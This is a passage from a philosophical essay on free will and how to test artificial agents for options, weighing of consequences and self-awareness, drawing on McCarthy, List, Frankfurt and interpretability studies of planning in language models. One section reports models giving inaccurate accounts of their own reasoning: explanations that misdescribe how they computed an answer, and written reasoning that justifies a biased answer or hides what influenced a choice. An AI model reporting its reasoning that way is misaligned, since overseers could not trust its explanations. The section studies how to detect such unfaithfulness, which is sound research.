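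They then imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which stores the person's knowledge. If we cut between the two, a person who doesn't know the President's private telephone number cannot dial it, though he could dial the same digits if someone read them out to him. Even this cut does not capture what a mother means when she says she cannot leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt her child's feelings.

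If "can" were narrowed until a person can do only what he actually does, the word would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes recommend using different cuts for different questions. None of the cuts described so far helps with the man who is afraid to go outside, because each comes after his fear in the chain of causes. The test leaves out whatever happens before the cut, which allows it to find options in a deterministic system but can also lead it to find too many.

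Whether a language-model agent has an option can depend on what we count as its choice. Suppose the agent has a tool for logging in to email accounts but does not know a certain customer's password. If its choice is the text it sends to the tool, it can open the account, because some string of characters is the password. If its choice is the earlier decision about what to attempt, and the system then has to find the means, it can't open the account, because the system doesn't have the password. A safety engineer might want the first result, and someone assessing the agent's choices might want the second.

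A tester must also decide which parts of a system to treat as the agent. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One divides the room into people, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads, both during the meeting and after it. A counting argument supports him. Few automata can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so a system that splits neatly in one way will very rarely split neatly in another. The usual division into people is therefore more than a convention. This argument may help less with language-model agents, because the model, its memory and its tools constantly exchange large amounts of text, and an engineer could reasonably draw the boundary in several places.

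### One state, two futures

List argues for a stronger claim than the conditional one. He says that doing otherwise can be outright possible for an agent in a deterministic world, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world.

For example, a robot has a parcel to deliver. Its program sends it to recharge if its battery is below 50% and to deliver the parcel otherwise.

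| Exact state | Coarser description | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 50.2%, parcel waiting | Battery about half full, parcel waiting | Delivers |
| Charge 49.8%, parcel waiting | Battery about half full, parcel waiting | Recharges |

Each exact state, or micro-state, has one successor. The coarser description, or macro-state, has two possible successors because either micro-state can realise it. In List's terms, the macro-state *supervenes* on the micro-state, so it cannot change unless the micro-state changes, but it is also *multiply realisable*, because different micro-states can give rise to it. Something is possible at a given time if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that time. Only one micro-level history matches, but two macro-level histories can match up to that time and then diverge. The macro-level can therefore be indeterministic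 even when the micro-level is deterministic.

List thinks that questions about agents belong at the coarser level. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. A person can get from London to Paris by plane in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of their bank balance. Similarly, someone who asks whether Brutus could have spared Caesar is asking about Brutus's capacities as an agent, not about what was possible given the world's entire physical history.

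An obvious objection is that the second future exists only because we have not looked closely enough. Anyone who reads the robot's meter at 49.8% knows that it is about to recharge, and people call it "about half full" only when they lack that information. List can answer that his notion does not depend on what anyone knows. The engineer who reads the meter learns which future will happen, but the coarse state is still consistent with both. He also argues that science has good reason to use the coarse level. Decision theory explains people's behaviour by assigning them a set of options, and adding or removing an option that nobody takes can change its prediction of which other option they will choose. If our best explanations of people rely on options, he thinks, we have as much reason to accept options as to accept electrons.

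This answer is weaker for the robot than for people. The robot recharged because of its exact charge, which the coarse description leaves out, so the objection seems right to me here. To avoid this objection, a description must include everything relevant to the agent's choice and still leave more than one action open. List thinks psychology meets this standard for people, because genes, upbringing and other influences at most change the probabilities of their actions. He accepts that a deterministic psychology would remove free will in his sense.

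Many programs might also lack options by this test. If a chess program breaks ties in a fixed way, the position and its scoring rule determine its move, and an explanation of its choice would cite those same two things. List denies free will to a simple chess computer, but for the same reason he denies it to a thermostat, which is that a mechanical account explains its behavior equally well. He would grant options to a system so complex that explaining it without treating it as an agent becomes infeasible. A critic could still ask whether the complexity has produced options or only made the mechanism harder to follow.

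*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) raises a different objection, based on Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything people do. Nobody has any choice about the past or the laws, so nobody has any choice about what they entail. The article points out that if we hold the laws and all the physical facts about the past fixed, only one future remains at every level, because the agent's state supervenes on the physical state. For the robot to deliver the parcel, its battery would have had to be at a different level beforehand. List therefore has to let some facts about the past vary. Other compatibilists do this openly and accept the drawbacks, but according to the article, List gives no argument for doing so.

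Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, offers a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agents. Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List's possibilities are still hypothetical, much like those of the compatibilists he wanted to improve on. Knowles, by contrast, thinks in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that critics often confuse context-dependent possibility with the conditional analysis, and wrongly assume that context-dependent possibility is less "categorical" than the kind incompatibilists want.

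I don't think List has refuted the incompatibilist, who can insist that an agent has options only if it could act differently with everything about the past held fixed. But a test built on that requirement would find no options in any deterministic system, whether the jammed controller or the translator in a deterministic world. To tell such systems apart, a tester has to let something vary, and List's view at least offers a principled way to decide what. The tester holds fixed the agent's goals, its information and the offers in front of it, then changes details that should not matter to the choice, such as the spacing of a document. If a language-model agent accepts a contract in some of these runs and declines it in others, both actions were consistent with what the tester held fixed.

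But a choice that changes with the spacing looks like a fluke. List acknowledges this problem and distinguishes what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it or what it endorses. Luther could have recanted, but he did not endorse recanting. So a test for options can at best show what was possible, and showing that the agent acted for a reason requires separate evidence.

### Randomness and unpredictability

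Some definitions of free will require unpredictability. In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) says that an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another at random. His example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it rains, cycles if the sky is grey, and walks if the weather is fine. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but then a switch may trip, for reasons partly or wholly unknown to the agent, and the agent picks at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

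Sanchis combines the two stages because he thinks an agent with only the predictable stage would resemble an accounting program, while one with only the random stage would behave erratically. Both concerns are reasonable, but putting the stages in sequence doesn't obviously resolve them. When the switch trips, the agent replaces the choice it had a reason for with an arbitrary one, much like Lavazza's man who rolls a die to decide whom to marry.

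List also places Krausová and Hazan's 2013 work on free will in artificial intelligence among the proposals that require unpredictability for free will. He rejects this requirement because people are often predictable precisely when they choose for reasons others understand.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. McCarthy describes three observers of a chess program. Superhuman Martians could work out its next move by following the electronics. Someone with less computing power could predict the move by running the same program on another computer. A human chess player might rule out the disastrous moves but be unable to say which of two good ones it will make. If unpredictability were the test, the same program would have free will for the chess player but not for the Martians.

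Language models make the problem easy to see, because the amount of randomness is a setting. At each step the model gives every possible next piece of text a score. The system then turns the scores into probabilities, using a number called the *temperature*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the score of item *i*, *T* is the temperature and *pᵢ* is the probability of choosing that item. Suppose an agent has to answer "accept" or "decline", and the model scores them 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent accepts about 73% of the time. At 2 the figure falls to about 62%, and at 0.5 it rises to about 88%. At 0, by convention, the agent always chooses the higher-scoring answer, which here is "accept".

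The scores are the same at every temperature. If randomness gave the agent free will, the operator could remove it by setting the temperature to 0 and restore it by raising the temperature, without changing anything the model had learned about contracts. On McCarthy and Hayes's account, the temperature doesn't affect what the agent can do, because cutting its output line and sending "decline" has the same effect at every setting. A tester can still use random sampling to find out which actions an agent might produce, but not whether the agent chose any of them.

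### Frankfurt's case against requiring options

Testing for options would be unnecessary if free will did not require them. Frankfurt's 1969 paper on alternate possibilities contains the best-known argument against requiring options, at least for moral responsibility. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and has the means to make sure that he does. Black prefers to stay hidden, so he will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he seems just as responsible for it as he would have been without Black.

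Some philosophers reply that Jones did have a small alternative, because he could have shown the sign Black was waiting for. But if the sign is an involuntary twitch, being able to twitch does not seem to make him responsible.

Libertarians have a better reply, which depends on how reliable the sign is. If it guarantees what Jones will decide, the story assumes a kind of determinism that libertarians already think removes responsibility. If it doesn't, Jones might still decide otherwise after Black has concluded that he need not intervene. This reply weakens the example for someone who is already a libertarian, but it is much less help to a compatibilist who wants to keep options in the definition.

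List suggests that compatibilists separate the agent's own state from that of its surroundings. Jones's inability to do otherwise comes from Black, not from anything in Jones. Those who treat abilities as dispositions similarly say that Jones keeps his ability to do otherwise while Black stands ready to block it. List would also keep the ability to do otherwise as a requirement, because free will without any such ability strikes him as "watered-down".

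An artificial agent could easily be in Jones's position. Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to decide refund claims, and a filter changes every refusal into an approval before it reaches the customer. The agent approves a claim because the goods arrived broken, so the filter has nothing to change. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition, the agent cannot refuse the refund, because no signal we could substitute for its output would reach the customer as a refusal while the filter is connected. The agent can still send a refusal to the filter, and if we remove the filter, it can refuse the refund.

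A tester should therefore run the agent with and without the filter and report both results. The filtered run shows what the agent can bring about for customers, and the unfiltered run shows what it can do by itself. Frankfurt's case gives a good reason not to treat the filtered result as decisive, because the filter removed an option but never stepped in, so it played no part in why the agent approved the claim.

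## Testing whether an agent weighs consequences and acts on the result

The shop's refund agent can approve or refuse a claim once someone removes the filter. It might still approve every claim that contains the word "broken", without working out the consequences of either answer. To meet the candidate definition, it must also compare consequences and act on the result. An agent can do one without the other, as the addict does when he ranks abstaining first and injects anyway.

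### McCarthy's two formulas

Between 2002 and 2005, McCarthy worked out a theory of the comparison, which he called simple deterministic free will. A deterministic process has it if it considers the consequences of alternative actions and does the action whose consequences it prefers. He wrote the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language in which *Result(a, s)* is the situation that would follow if the agent did action *a* in situation *s*. For a choice between two actions, he needed two formulas:

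$$\text{Occurs}(\text{Does}(actor, \text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s)), s)$$

$$\text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } \text{Prefers}(actor, \text{Result}(a_1, s), \text{Result}(a_2, s)) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first formula means that the actor does whichever action *Choose* picks. The second means that *Choose* picks action 1 if the actor prefers the result of action 1 to that of action 2, and picks action 2 otherwise. A deterministic theory has to settle ties somehow, and this one settles them in favor of action 2.

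McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. Action A1 would leave him with $2 million and A2 with $1 million. *Result* gives both outcomes, but not which one John will bring about. Since he prefers having $2 million, *Choose* picks A1, and by the first formula John does A1. If the sums were swapped, he would do A2.

The two parts of McCarthy's theory are *Result*, which lists the outcomes, and *Choose*, which picks between them. The outcomes are John's approximations, not complete states of the world, so he can be wrong about them. If A1 turned out to be a fraud and he lost everything, he would still have compared consequences, though badly.

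In McCarthy's theory, an animal exercises free will when it weighs the danger to its eyes before pushing through some bushes, but not when it blinks at something flying toward its eye. Training often replaces comparison with an automatic response, so the theory has the awkward implication that people would exercise less free will in whatever they do best. Lavazza, by contrast, ties free will to trained skills. A tester could partly reconcile the two views by checking whether a skilled person starts comparing options again when circumstances change.

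### The same moves from a table

A program for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can try each legal move, follow the possible replies and pick the move that leads to the best result. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. That is few enough for a second program to store the right move for every position in a table and look it up instead.

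Both programs play identically, but McCarthy attributes simple deterministic free will only to the one that tries out moves, because he thinks it depends on a system's structure as well as its behavior. Someone had to compare consequences to fill in the other program's table, but that happened before the game and outside the program.

A program can compare consequences using stored information. Suppose the table listed the outcome of each position (win, draw or loss) instead of the best move. A program that looked up the outcome of every available move and picked the move with the best one would still be comparing consequences, even though it didn't calculate them.

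McCarthy also considered a version of his theory in which agents have preferences between actions rather than between their results. He doubted this version because he could not see how to represent everyday preferences between actions except through their results. Another reason for doubt is that we could read the look-up program's table of moves as a list of preferred actions. The program might then have free will under this version, though it does not under the original theory.

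Behavior still provides some evidence. Ken Thompson built chess programs that used tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces, but a table for the full game is infeasible. McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for full chess must look ahead. A system that copes with a vast number of new positions is certainly not looking up each one, but it might rely on general rules of thumb about good positions instead of looking ahead. Finding out usually requires examining the system's workings. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites one such examination, in which Jenner and colleagues found evidence of learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing neural network.

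Changing the goal is another way to tell the programs apart. Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. The program that tries out moves will play the new game well if someone changes only how it ranks outcomes. The look-up program has no separate goal to change, so someone would have to rewrite its table.

### Six baffles and a prize

Researchers can't inspect an ape's decision process by reading its code, as they can with a program, so McCarthy proposed an experiment. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle, a plate that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus before choosing.

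With a single baffle, the ape might just learn which way to push the lever for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles, each with two settings, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. The ape practises on 32 of them and is then tested on the other 32. McCarthy thought that if it succeeds without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it predicts the bounces.

An ape that guesses has a one-half chance of getting each trial right, so on average it will get 16 of the 32. Its probability of getting at least 24 right is

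$$P(X \ge 24) = \sum_{k=24}^{32} \binom{32}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.0035$$

where *X* is the number of correct trials and the bracketed term counts the ways of getting exactly *k* right. This is about 1 in 286, so a score of 24 is good evidence that one particular ape was not guessing. If 20 apes took the test and all of them guessed, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one reached 24.

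An ape could get all 32 right without either guessing or foresight, depending on the layout of the baffles, which McCarthy does not specify. If the last baffle alone decided where the prize came out, the ape could learn to watch that baffle and ignore the other five.

In a better layout, each baffle would either send the prize to the other side or let it continue on the same side, so the outcome would depend on whether the number of crossings was odd or even. An agent that watched only one baffle would do no better than guessing. Copying whatever worked in the most similar practice arrangement would be worse, because that arrangement would usually differ by one baffle, and changing one baffle always reverses the answer.

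An agent could still learn to count the crossings and push the lever one way for odd numbers and the other way for even. That seems unlikely for an ape but less so for a neural network. To check, the experimenter could take a baffle that is set to "cross" and move it out of the prize's path. An agent that follows the prize in its mind would ignore this baffle, while one that only counts crossings would include it and choose the wrong side.

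An ape could also score well for more mundane reasons. The person who sets the baffles knows the answer and might glance towards it, so a machine should set them. If the ape gets prizes during the test, it may keep learning, so early trials are more informative than late ones. A low score is also hard to interpret, because an ape might foresee three bounces but lose track after four.

McCarthy believed that almost no animals compare consequences, though he reported that Dennett had told him by phone of experiments suggesting that apes sometimes do. For frogs, he suggested looking for evidence in brain activity. Suppose that an area of a frog's brain responds differently to the taste of different flies, and that the same area becomes active when the frog merely sees a fly. If the two taste patterns became active in turn when a frog saw two flies, and the frog then consistently chose according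 to taste, McCarthy would concede that it had compared them. This would still be a correlation, and an experimenter who could make the frog choose the other fly by altering one of the taste patterns would have much stronger evidence.

### Changing one thing at a time

List's test of causal control rests on two conditions from List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. In relevantly similar situations, the effect must always be present when the cause is present and always absent when the cause is absent.

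We can try this on a purchasing program that chooses between two paper suppliers. Supplier A charges £400 and delivers in five days. Supplier B charges £460 and delivers the next day. The program's goal is the lowest price, and it buys from A. The table shows what three programs would do if we changed one thing and kept everything else the same.

| What the tester changes | Program that compares the offers | Program that takes the first offer listed | Program with two fixed rules |
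|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the goal is the lowest price and A is listed first | A | A | A |
| The goal becomes the fastest delivery | B | A | B |
| B is listed first | A | B | A |
| A's price rises to £500 | B | A | A |

The program with two fixed rules buys from A if its goal is price and from B if its goal is speed. Changing the goal shows whether the purchase depends on it, and reordering the list shows whether the same goal still leads to the same purchase. The program that takes the first offer fails both tests. The program with fixed rules passes both, although it never reads the offers. Only the price rise reveals this, because it changes the program's information while its goal stays the same. The candidate definition's control condition covers beliefs as well as goals, so a tester needs to vary both.

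The tester also has to choose offers so that the two goals favour different suppliers. If A were both cheaper and faster, even the program that compares offers would choose A whether the goal was price or speed, so the test could not show which goal determined the choice.

The two conditions also identify how specific a cause should be. List and Menzies describe a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, the target's redness makes the difference, not its exact shade, because the pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red. Similarly, suppose the purchasing program gives price a weight of 0.7 and would buy from A at any weight above 0.6. What makes the difference is that the weight is above 0.6, not that it is exactly 0.7 or that the chip storing it is in a particular electrical state.

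List and Menzies use this point to argue that intentions cause actions. They discuss an experiment in which Andersen and colleagues used recordings of monkeys' neurons to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The recordings were averages, and many detailed patterns of firing can have the same average. If another pattern with that average would have led to the same reach, the intention made the difference rather than the particular pattern.

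These conditions need adjusting for language models. A model that chooses its words partly at random may act differently in similar situations, so a tester has to compare how often it buys from A under each goal. Rewriting the goal in the instructions is also a crude change, because an agent told to favour "fast" offers might pick B because the word "fast" appears in B's advertisement, without comparing delivery times. A tester can avoid this problem by changing something inside the model and leaving the text alone.

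Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such changes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a particular concept. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped to produce "Austin". When they suppressed those features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the question still mentioned Dallas. So the answer depended on an intermediate state that works much like a belief.

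### Planning a rhyme

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts improvisation with planning. A language model that improvises would write a line word by word and find a rhyme when it reached the end, while one that plans would choose the rhyme in advance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme before writing the line that ended in it, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise. They gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been choosing them to lead to the rhyme.

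They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the word they had chosen. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. This could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the method missed some plans. They chose to present successful cases, and report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

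In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to produce a particular later word or idea and also causes it to write something leading up to that word or idea. They call these forward and backward planning. Finding a future word in the model's internal activity is not enough, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would have predictable output without needing a plan.

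Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, the model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made the models worse at writing "an", and strengthening those features helped in cases where the models had failed.

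Rhyming produced much weaker evidence. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. When the researchers altered the features for the rhyming sound, the larger models switched to the new sound in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it easier to predict. These models seemed to write most of the line first and retrieve the rhyming sound near the end.

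Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reached a more generous conclusion. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between first lines with one rhyming sound and those with another, then added this difference at a single *token* (a word or part of a word) near the end of the first line. In one example, the model's next line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

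They then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in that word again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have contained clues to it. They concluded that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind.

Ma and Rui's results suggest that conclusion is too strong. In the larger models of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme, 63% of the time at the most effective layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept using the last word of the first line.

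The disagreement is partly about what an intervention on that last word shows. The model has to rhyme with that word, so altering its internal representation could change the task rather than a plan for carrying it out. A model that improvises would also produce a different rhyme after this change. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test is better evidence because it measures the words in between. However, the added activity might carry some meaning as well as sound, since many "-ight" words concern light and darkness, and a line about brightness makes "light" easy to guess.

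The evidence for planning is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku and some Gemma models. Hanna and Ameisen found stronger signs of planning in larger models, as did Maar and colleagues. None of the teams tested the largest models in use in 2026, so their results probably do not show the limit of what language models can do.

Even clear planning would not fully match McCarthy's formulas, which also require an agent to predict the result of each option and prefer one. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two possible endings for a line and wrote towards one of them, much as Aristotle's doctor works backwards from health. But no one has shown that it predicted the line each ending would produce and preferred one. To show that, a researcher would have to find both predicted lines inside the model, make one of them worse, and see the choice change.

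### Whether the written reasoning does the work

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A purchasing agent might write that supplier A is cheaper, that supplier B is faster and that the office can wait, and then buy from A. The written reasoning might leave out whatever determined the choice, even though it reads like an open comparison of consequences.

Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and how it explained its answer. Inside the model, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, separately from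 learning to add.

That explanation came after the answer, so it does not show that reasoning written beforehand has no effect. Maar and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that models biased towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. For newer reasoning models, Maar and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as evidence of the same problem. They argue that in these cases the model already has the answer when it starts writing the reasoning. The same result can therefore count as evidence of planning and as evidence against trusting the written comparison.

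To check whether the purchasing agent's written reasoning discloses what influenced its choice, a tester could add a note that the manager likes supplier B. Suppose that in 100 pairs of runs, each with one run with the note and one without, the agent switches from A to B in 30 pairs, and its reasoning mentions the note in 6 of those. The reasoning would then have disclosed the note's influence in only 20% of the switches. In the other 24, the agent might have written about delivery times even though the manager's preference decided the purchase.

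Written reasoning can affect a language model's choice even when it is incomplete, because the model takes the text it has already written as input for the next token. A written comparison can therefore carry information forward to the choice, unlike an explanation a person gives after choosing. Writing the comparison down may matter a good deal when it is long, because Hanna and Ameisen rarely found their models planning more than a few words ahead without writing anything down.

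To test for such an effect, a tester can stop the agent after it has compared the offers, edit its reasoning so that A costs £500, and let it continue. If it buys from B, the written comparison made a difference. If it still buys from A, the result is less clear, because the original offer is still in its input and it may have gone back to the correct price. The tester should then read what it writes next. An agent that corrects the £500 and then buys from A is still using the prices. But an agent that accepts £500 as A's price, repeats that it wants the cheapest paper and buys from A anyway is probably choosing on some other basis.

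## What it means to be aware of oneself as the chooser

A purchasing program can compare two suppliers' offers and buy based on the comparison without representing itself. The candidate definition also requires the program to be aware of itself as the chooser, which could mean at least four things.

### Four things the phrase can mean

Ruth works at an open-air theatre. At four in the afternoon the forecast turns bad, and the duty manager has to decide by six whether to cancel the evening's play.

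Ruth might *represent the options as a set* by thinking about going ahead and cancelling together, not only one after the other. If she does, she may notice that both are bad and ring the church to ask whether its hall is free. An agent that only scores its options one at a time has no reason to make that call, because it doesn't represent that it has too few options.

She might also *represent that the outcome depends on a decision nobody has made yet*. She can learn more about the storm by checking the radar, but somebody still has to decide whether the play goes ahead.

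Ruth may not yet know who that somebody is. Suppose she swapped shifts last week and forgot. She thinks a colleague is on duty, and she is getting annoyed that the duty manager is leaving it so late. The philosopher John Perry described a similar mistake of his own in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar round the aisles of a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was looking for.

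Perry stopped when he thought "*I* am making a mess". He could have learned the culprit's height and kept walking, or even the culprit's name, if he had forgotten that it was his own. Similarly, Ruth can read on the rota that R. Kemp is on duty, but this will lead her to decide only if she knows that she is R. Kemp and so *identifies the decider as herself*.

Finally, Ruth might *know the act afterwards as her own*. When a customer complains the next morning, she remembers cancelling. If she had forgotten, she could find her initials in the log and conclude that she must have done it, but her colleague could find that out in the same way. Losing this knowledge doesn't change the original choice, even if a blow to the head wipes out her memory an hour after she decides.

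The candidate definition requires only that Ruth represent the unmade decision and identify herself as the decider. She needs some grasp of her options to do this, but she doesn't have to consider whether there are enough of them, or remember anything tomorrow. She could also know that a decision is hers without knowing the options, for example if she woke from a nap certain that she had to decide something by six but unable to remember what.

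### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy divides free will into an external aspect and an introspective one. The external aspect is the set of results that an agent can achieve:

$$\text{Poss}(P, s) = \{x \mid \text{Can}(P, x, s)\}$$

Here *P* is the agent, *s* is the situation and *x* is a result, such as checkmate in three moves. The introspective aspect is what the agent knows about this set. The set and the agent's knowledge of it can differ a good deal. A chess program can achieve many results, but it usually just scores each legal move and plays the best. A human player also notices when a position is "cramped", meaning that few of the available moves avoid disaster, and may cramp an opponent on purpose. McCarthy suspected that a program using a millionth of the computation of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, would need this richer grasp of its choices to play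 as well.

He thought that quite simple systems could represent the thought "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. Three formulas express it:

$$\text{Possible}(a, s) \rightarrow \text{Can}(\text{Result}(a, s), s)$$

$$\text{Can}(\text{Result}(a, s), s) \land \forall s'\,[\text{Can}(s', s) \land s' \neq \text{Result}(a, s) \rightarrow s' <_{good} \text{Result}(a, s)] \rightarrow \text{Should}(a, s)$$

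$$\text{Can}(\text{Result}(a, s), s) \land \text{Result}(a', s) <_{good} \text{Result}(a, s) \rightarrow \neg \text{WillDo}(a', s)$$

The top line means that if an action is possible, the agent can bring about its result. The middle line means that the agent should do an action if its result is better than every other result the agent can bring about. The printed formula leaves out the condition *s′ ≠ Result(a, s)*, although the explanation in words includes "other". Without this condition, no action could qualify, because no result is better than itself. The bottom line means that the agent won't do an action if it can achieve something better.

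Suppose the church hall is free, and Ruth would rather hold the play there than cancel it or hold it in a thunderstorm. The formulas imply that she can go ahead outdoors, should move to the hall, and will not go ahead outdoors.

However, the formulas have no symbol for the agent, so the "I" has disappeared. McCarthy says that adding one would be easy. Adding a name certainly is, but Perry could have known the name of the man with the torn sack and still not known whom to stop. A defender could answer that a robot running these formulas doesn't need the word "I", since it carries out whatever action they prescribe and no other agent acts on them. That seems fair for a robot on its own, but it works less well for several agents that share a memory, because the stored sentence "moving to the hall is best" doesn't settle which of them should ring the church.

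Simple deterministic free will requires none of this self-knowledge. McCarthy says a process can have this kind of free will without being conscious of it or able to talk about it, as chess programs do, but the same paper ends by calling knowledge of one's choices "essential" to any kind of free will. The two remarks are consistent if "knowledge" only means that the program has a list of its moves in a form it can use.

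McCarthy thought free will came in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little and a person has a lot. On that view, self-awareness adds to an agent's free will but isn't required for it. Defining free will as choosing while aware of oneself as the chooser is stricter, because an agent that compares its options without knowing it is choosing then has no free will. The stricter definition would be more plausible if nobody could deliberate without that knowledge, which is roughly what Kant believed.

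### Deliberating under the idea of freedom

Kant argued in 1785 that a rational being's will can be its own only "under the idea of freedom". This claim concerns how a deliberator has to regard herself, and it leaves open whether she is right. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, explains that by freedom Kant meant the power to act without earlier conditions causally determining how one uses that power. Kant thought we cannot establish that we have this power, or even that it is possible, but only that we can think of ourselves as having it without inconsistency.

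According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, all sides accept that deliberation presupposes some belief in freedom, but they disagree about what that belief is. Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and others think a deliberator must believe that nothing yet determines what she will do. If so, a determinist holds contradictory beliefs whenever she deliberates.

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, defends a weaker reading. A hiker stops at a fork, and his companion asks whether he can take either path. Certainly, he says, depending on which one he chooses. Does he know of anything that will cause him to choose one of them? No, and as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan builds his theory on "as far as he can tell". A person takes an action to be open, he says, when she presumes two things:

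- *Efficacy*: she would do it if and only if she chose to.
- *Contingency*: nothing she believes settles whether she will do it.

A determinist can presume both. She believes that something already fixes which path she will take, but she has no belief about which path it is. Kapitan suspects that the stronger reading appeals partly because people confuse not believing that their choice is determined with believing that it isn't.

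Kapitan's best example is Nadia, in an ice cream shop. She would eat chocolate if she chose to, but it gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste, so she believes these things will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate isn't open to her, even though her choice would be effective. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars already rule out her choosing one of the other 32 flavours, but hasn't told her which. On the stronger reading, she can no longer deliberate rationally about what to order and has to go without. This seems absurd, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get whatever she asks for. Kapitan admits that people's intuitions may clash here and that experimental psychology might have to settle the question.

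Kapitan requires a deliberator to see himself as not yet having decided, and as not yet believing that he will do one thing or the other. He adds that "he" and "himself" have to stand for the person's own use of "I". The case of Mr Hawkins shows why the requirement is about how the deliberator sees himself, rather than whether he is ignorant of what he will do. At ten in the morning, Mr Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three and asks his secretary to remind him. At 2:44 he has forgotten, and he starts wondering whether to play golf. He hasn't dropped his earlier decision, because he readily accepts the reminder a minute later. So in a sense he already believed that he would go bowling when he deliberated about golf.

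If this is right, anyone who deliberates already represents the decision as unmade and identifies himself as the one making it. The candidate definition's awareness condition would then add nothing to a requirement to deliberate, though it would still add something to McCarthy's bare comparison of consequences. But Kapitan allows these presumptions to be dispositions that a person takes for granted and may be unable to put into words, so someone who couldn't report them might still have them.

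Peter van Inwagen holds that deliberating shows a belief in one's own freedom. He gives a case that challenges any account of deliberation based on ignorance alone. A man is in a room with two doors and believes that one is locked, but has no idea which. Nothing he believes rules out leaving by either door, yet it seems he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin remarks that he can deliberate about which handle to jiggle. The worry is that a determinist is always in this man's position, because she believes that all of her options except one are closed.

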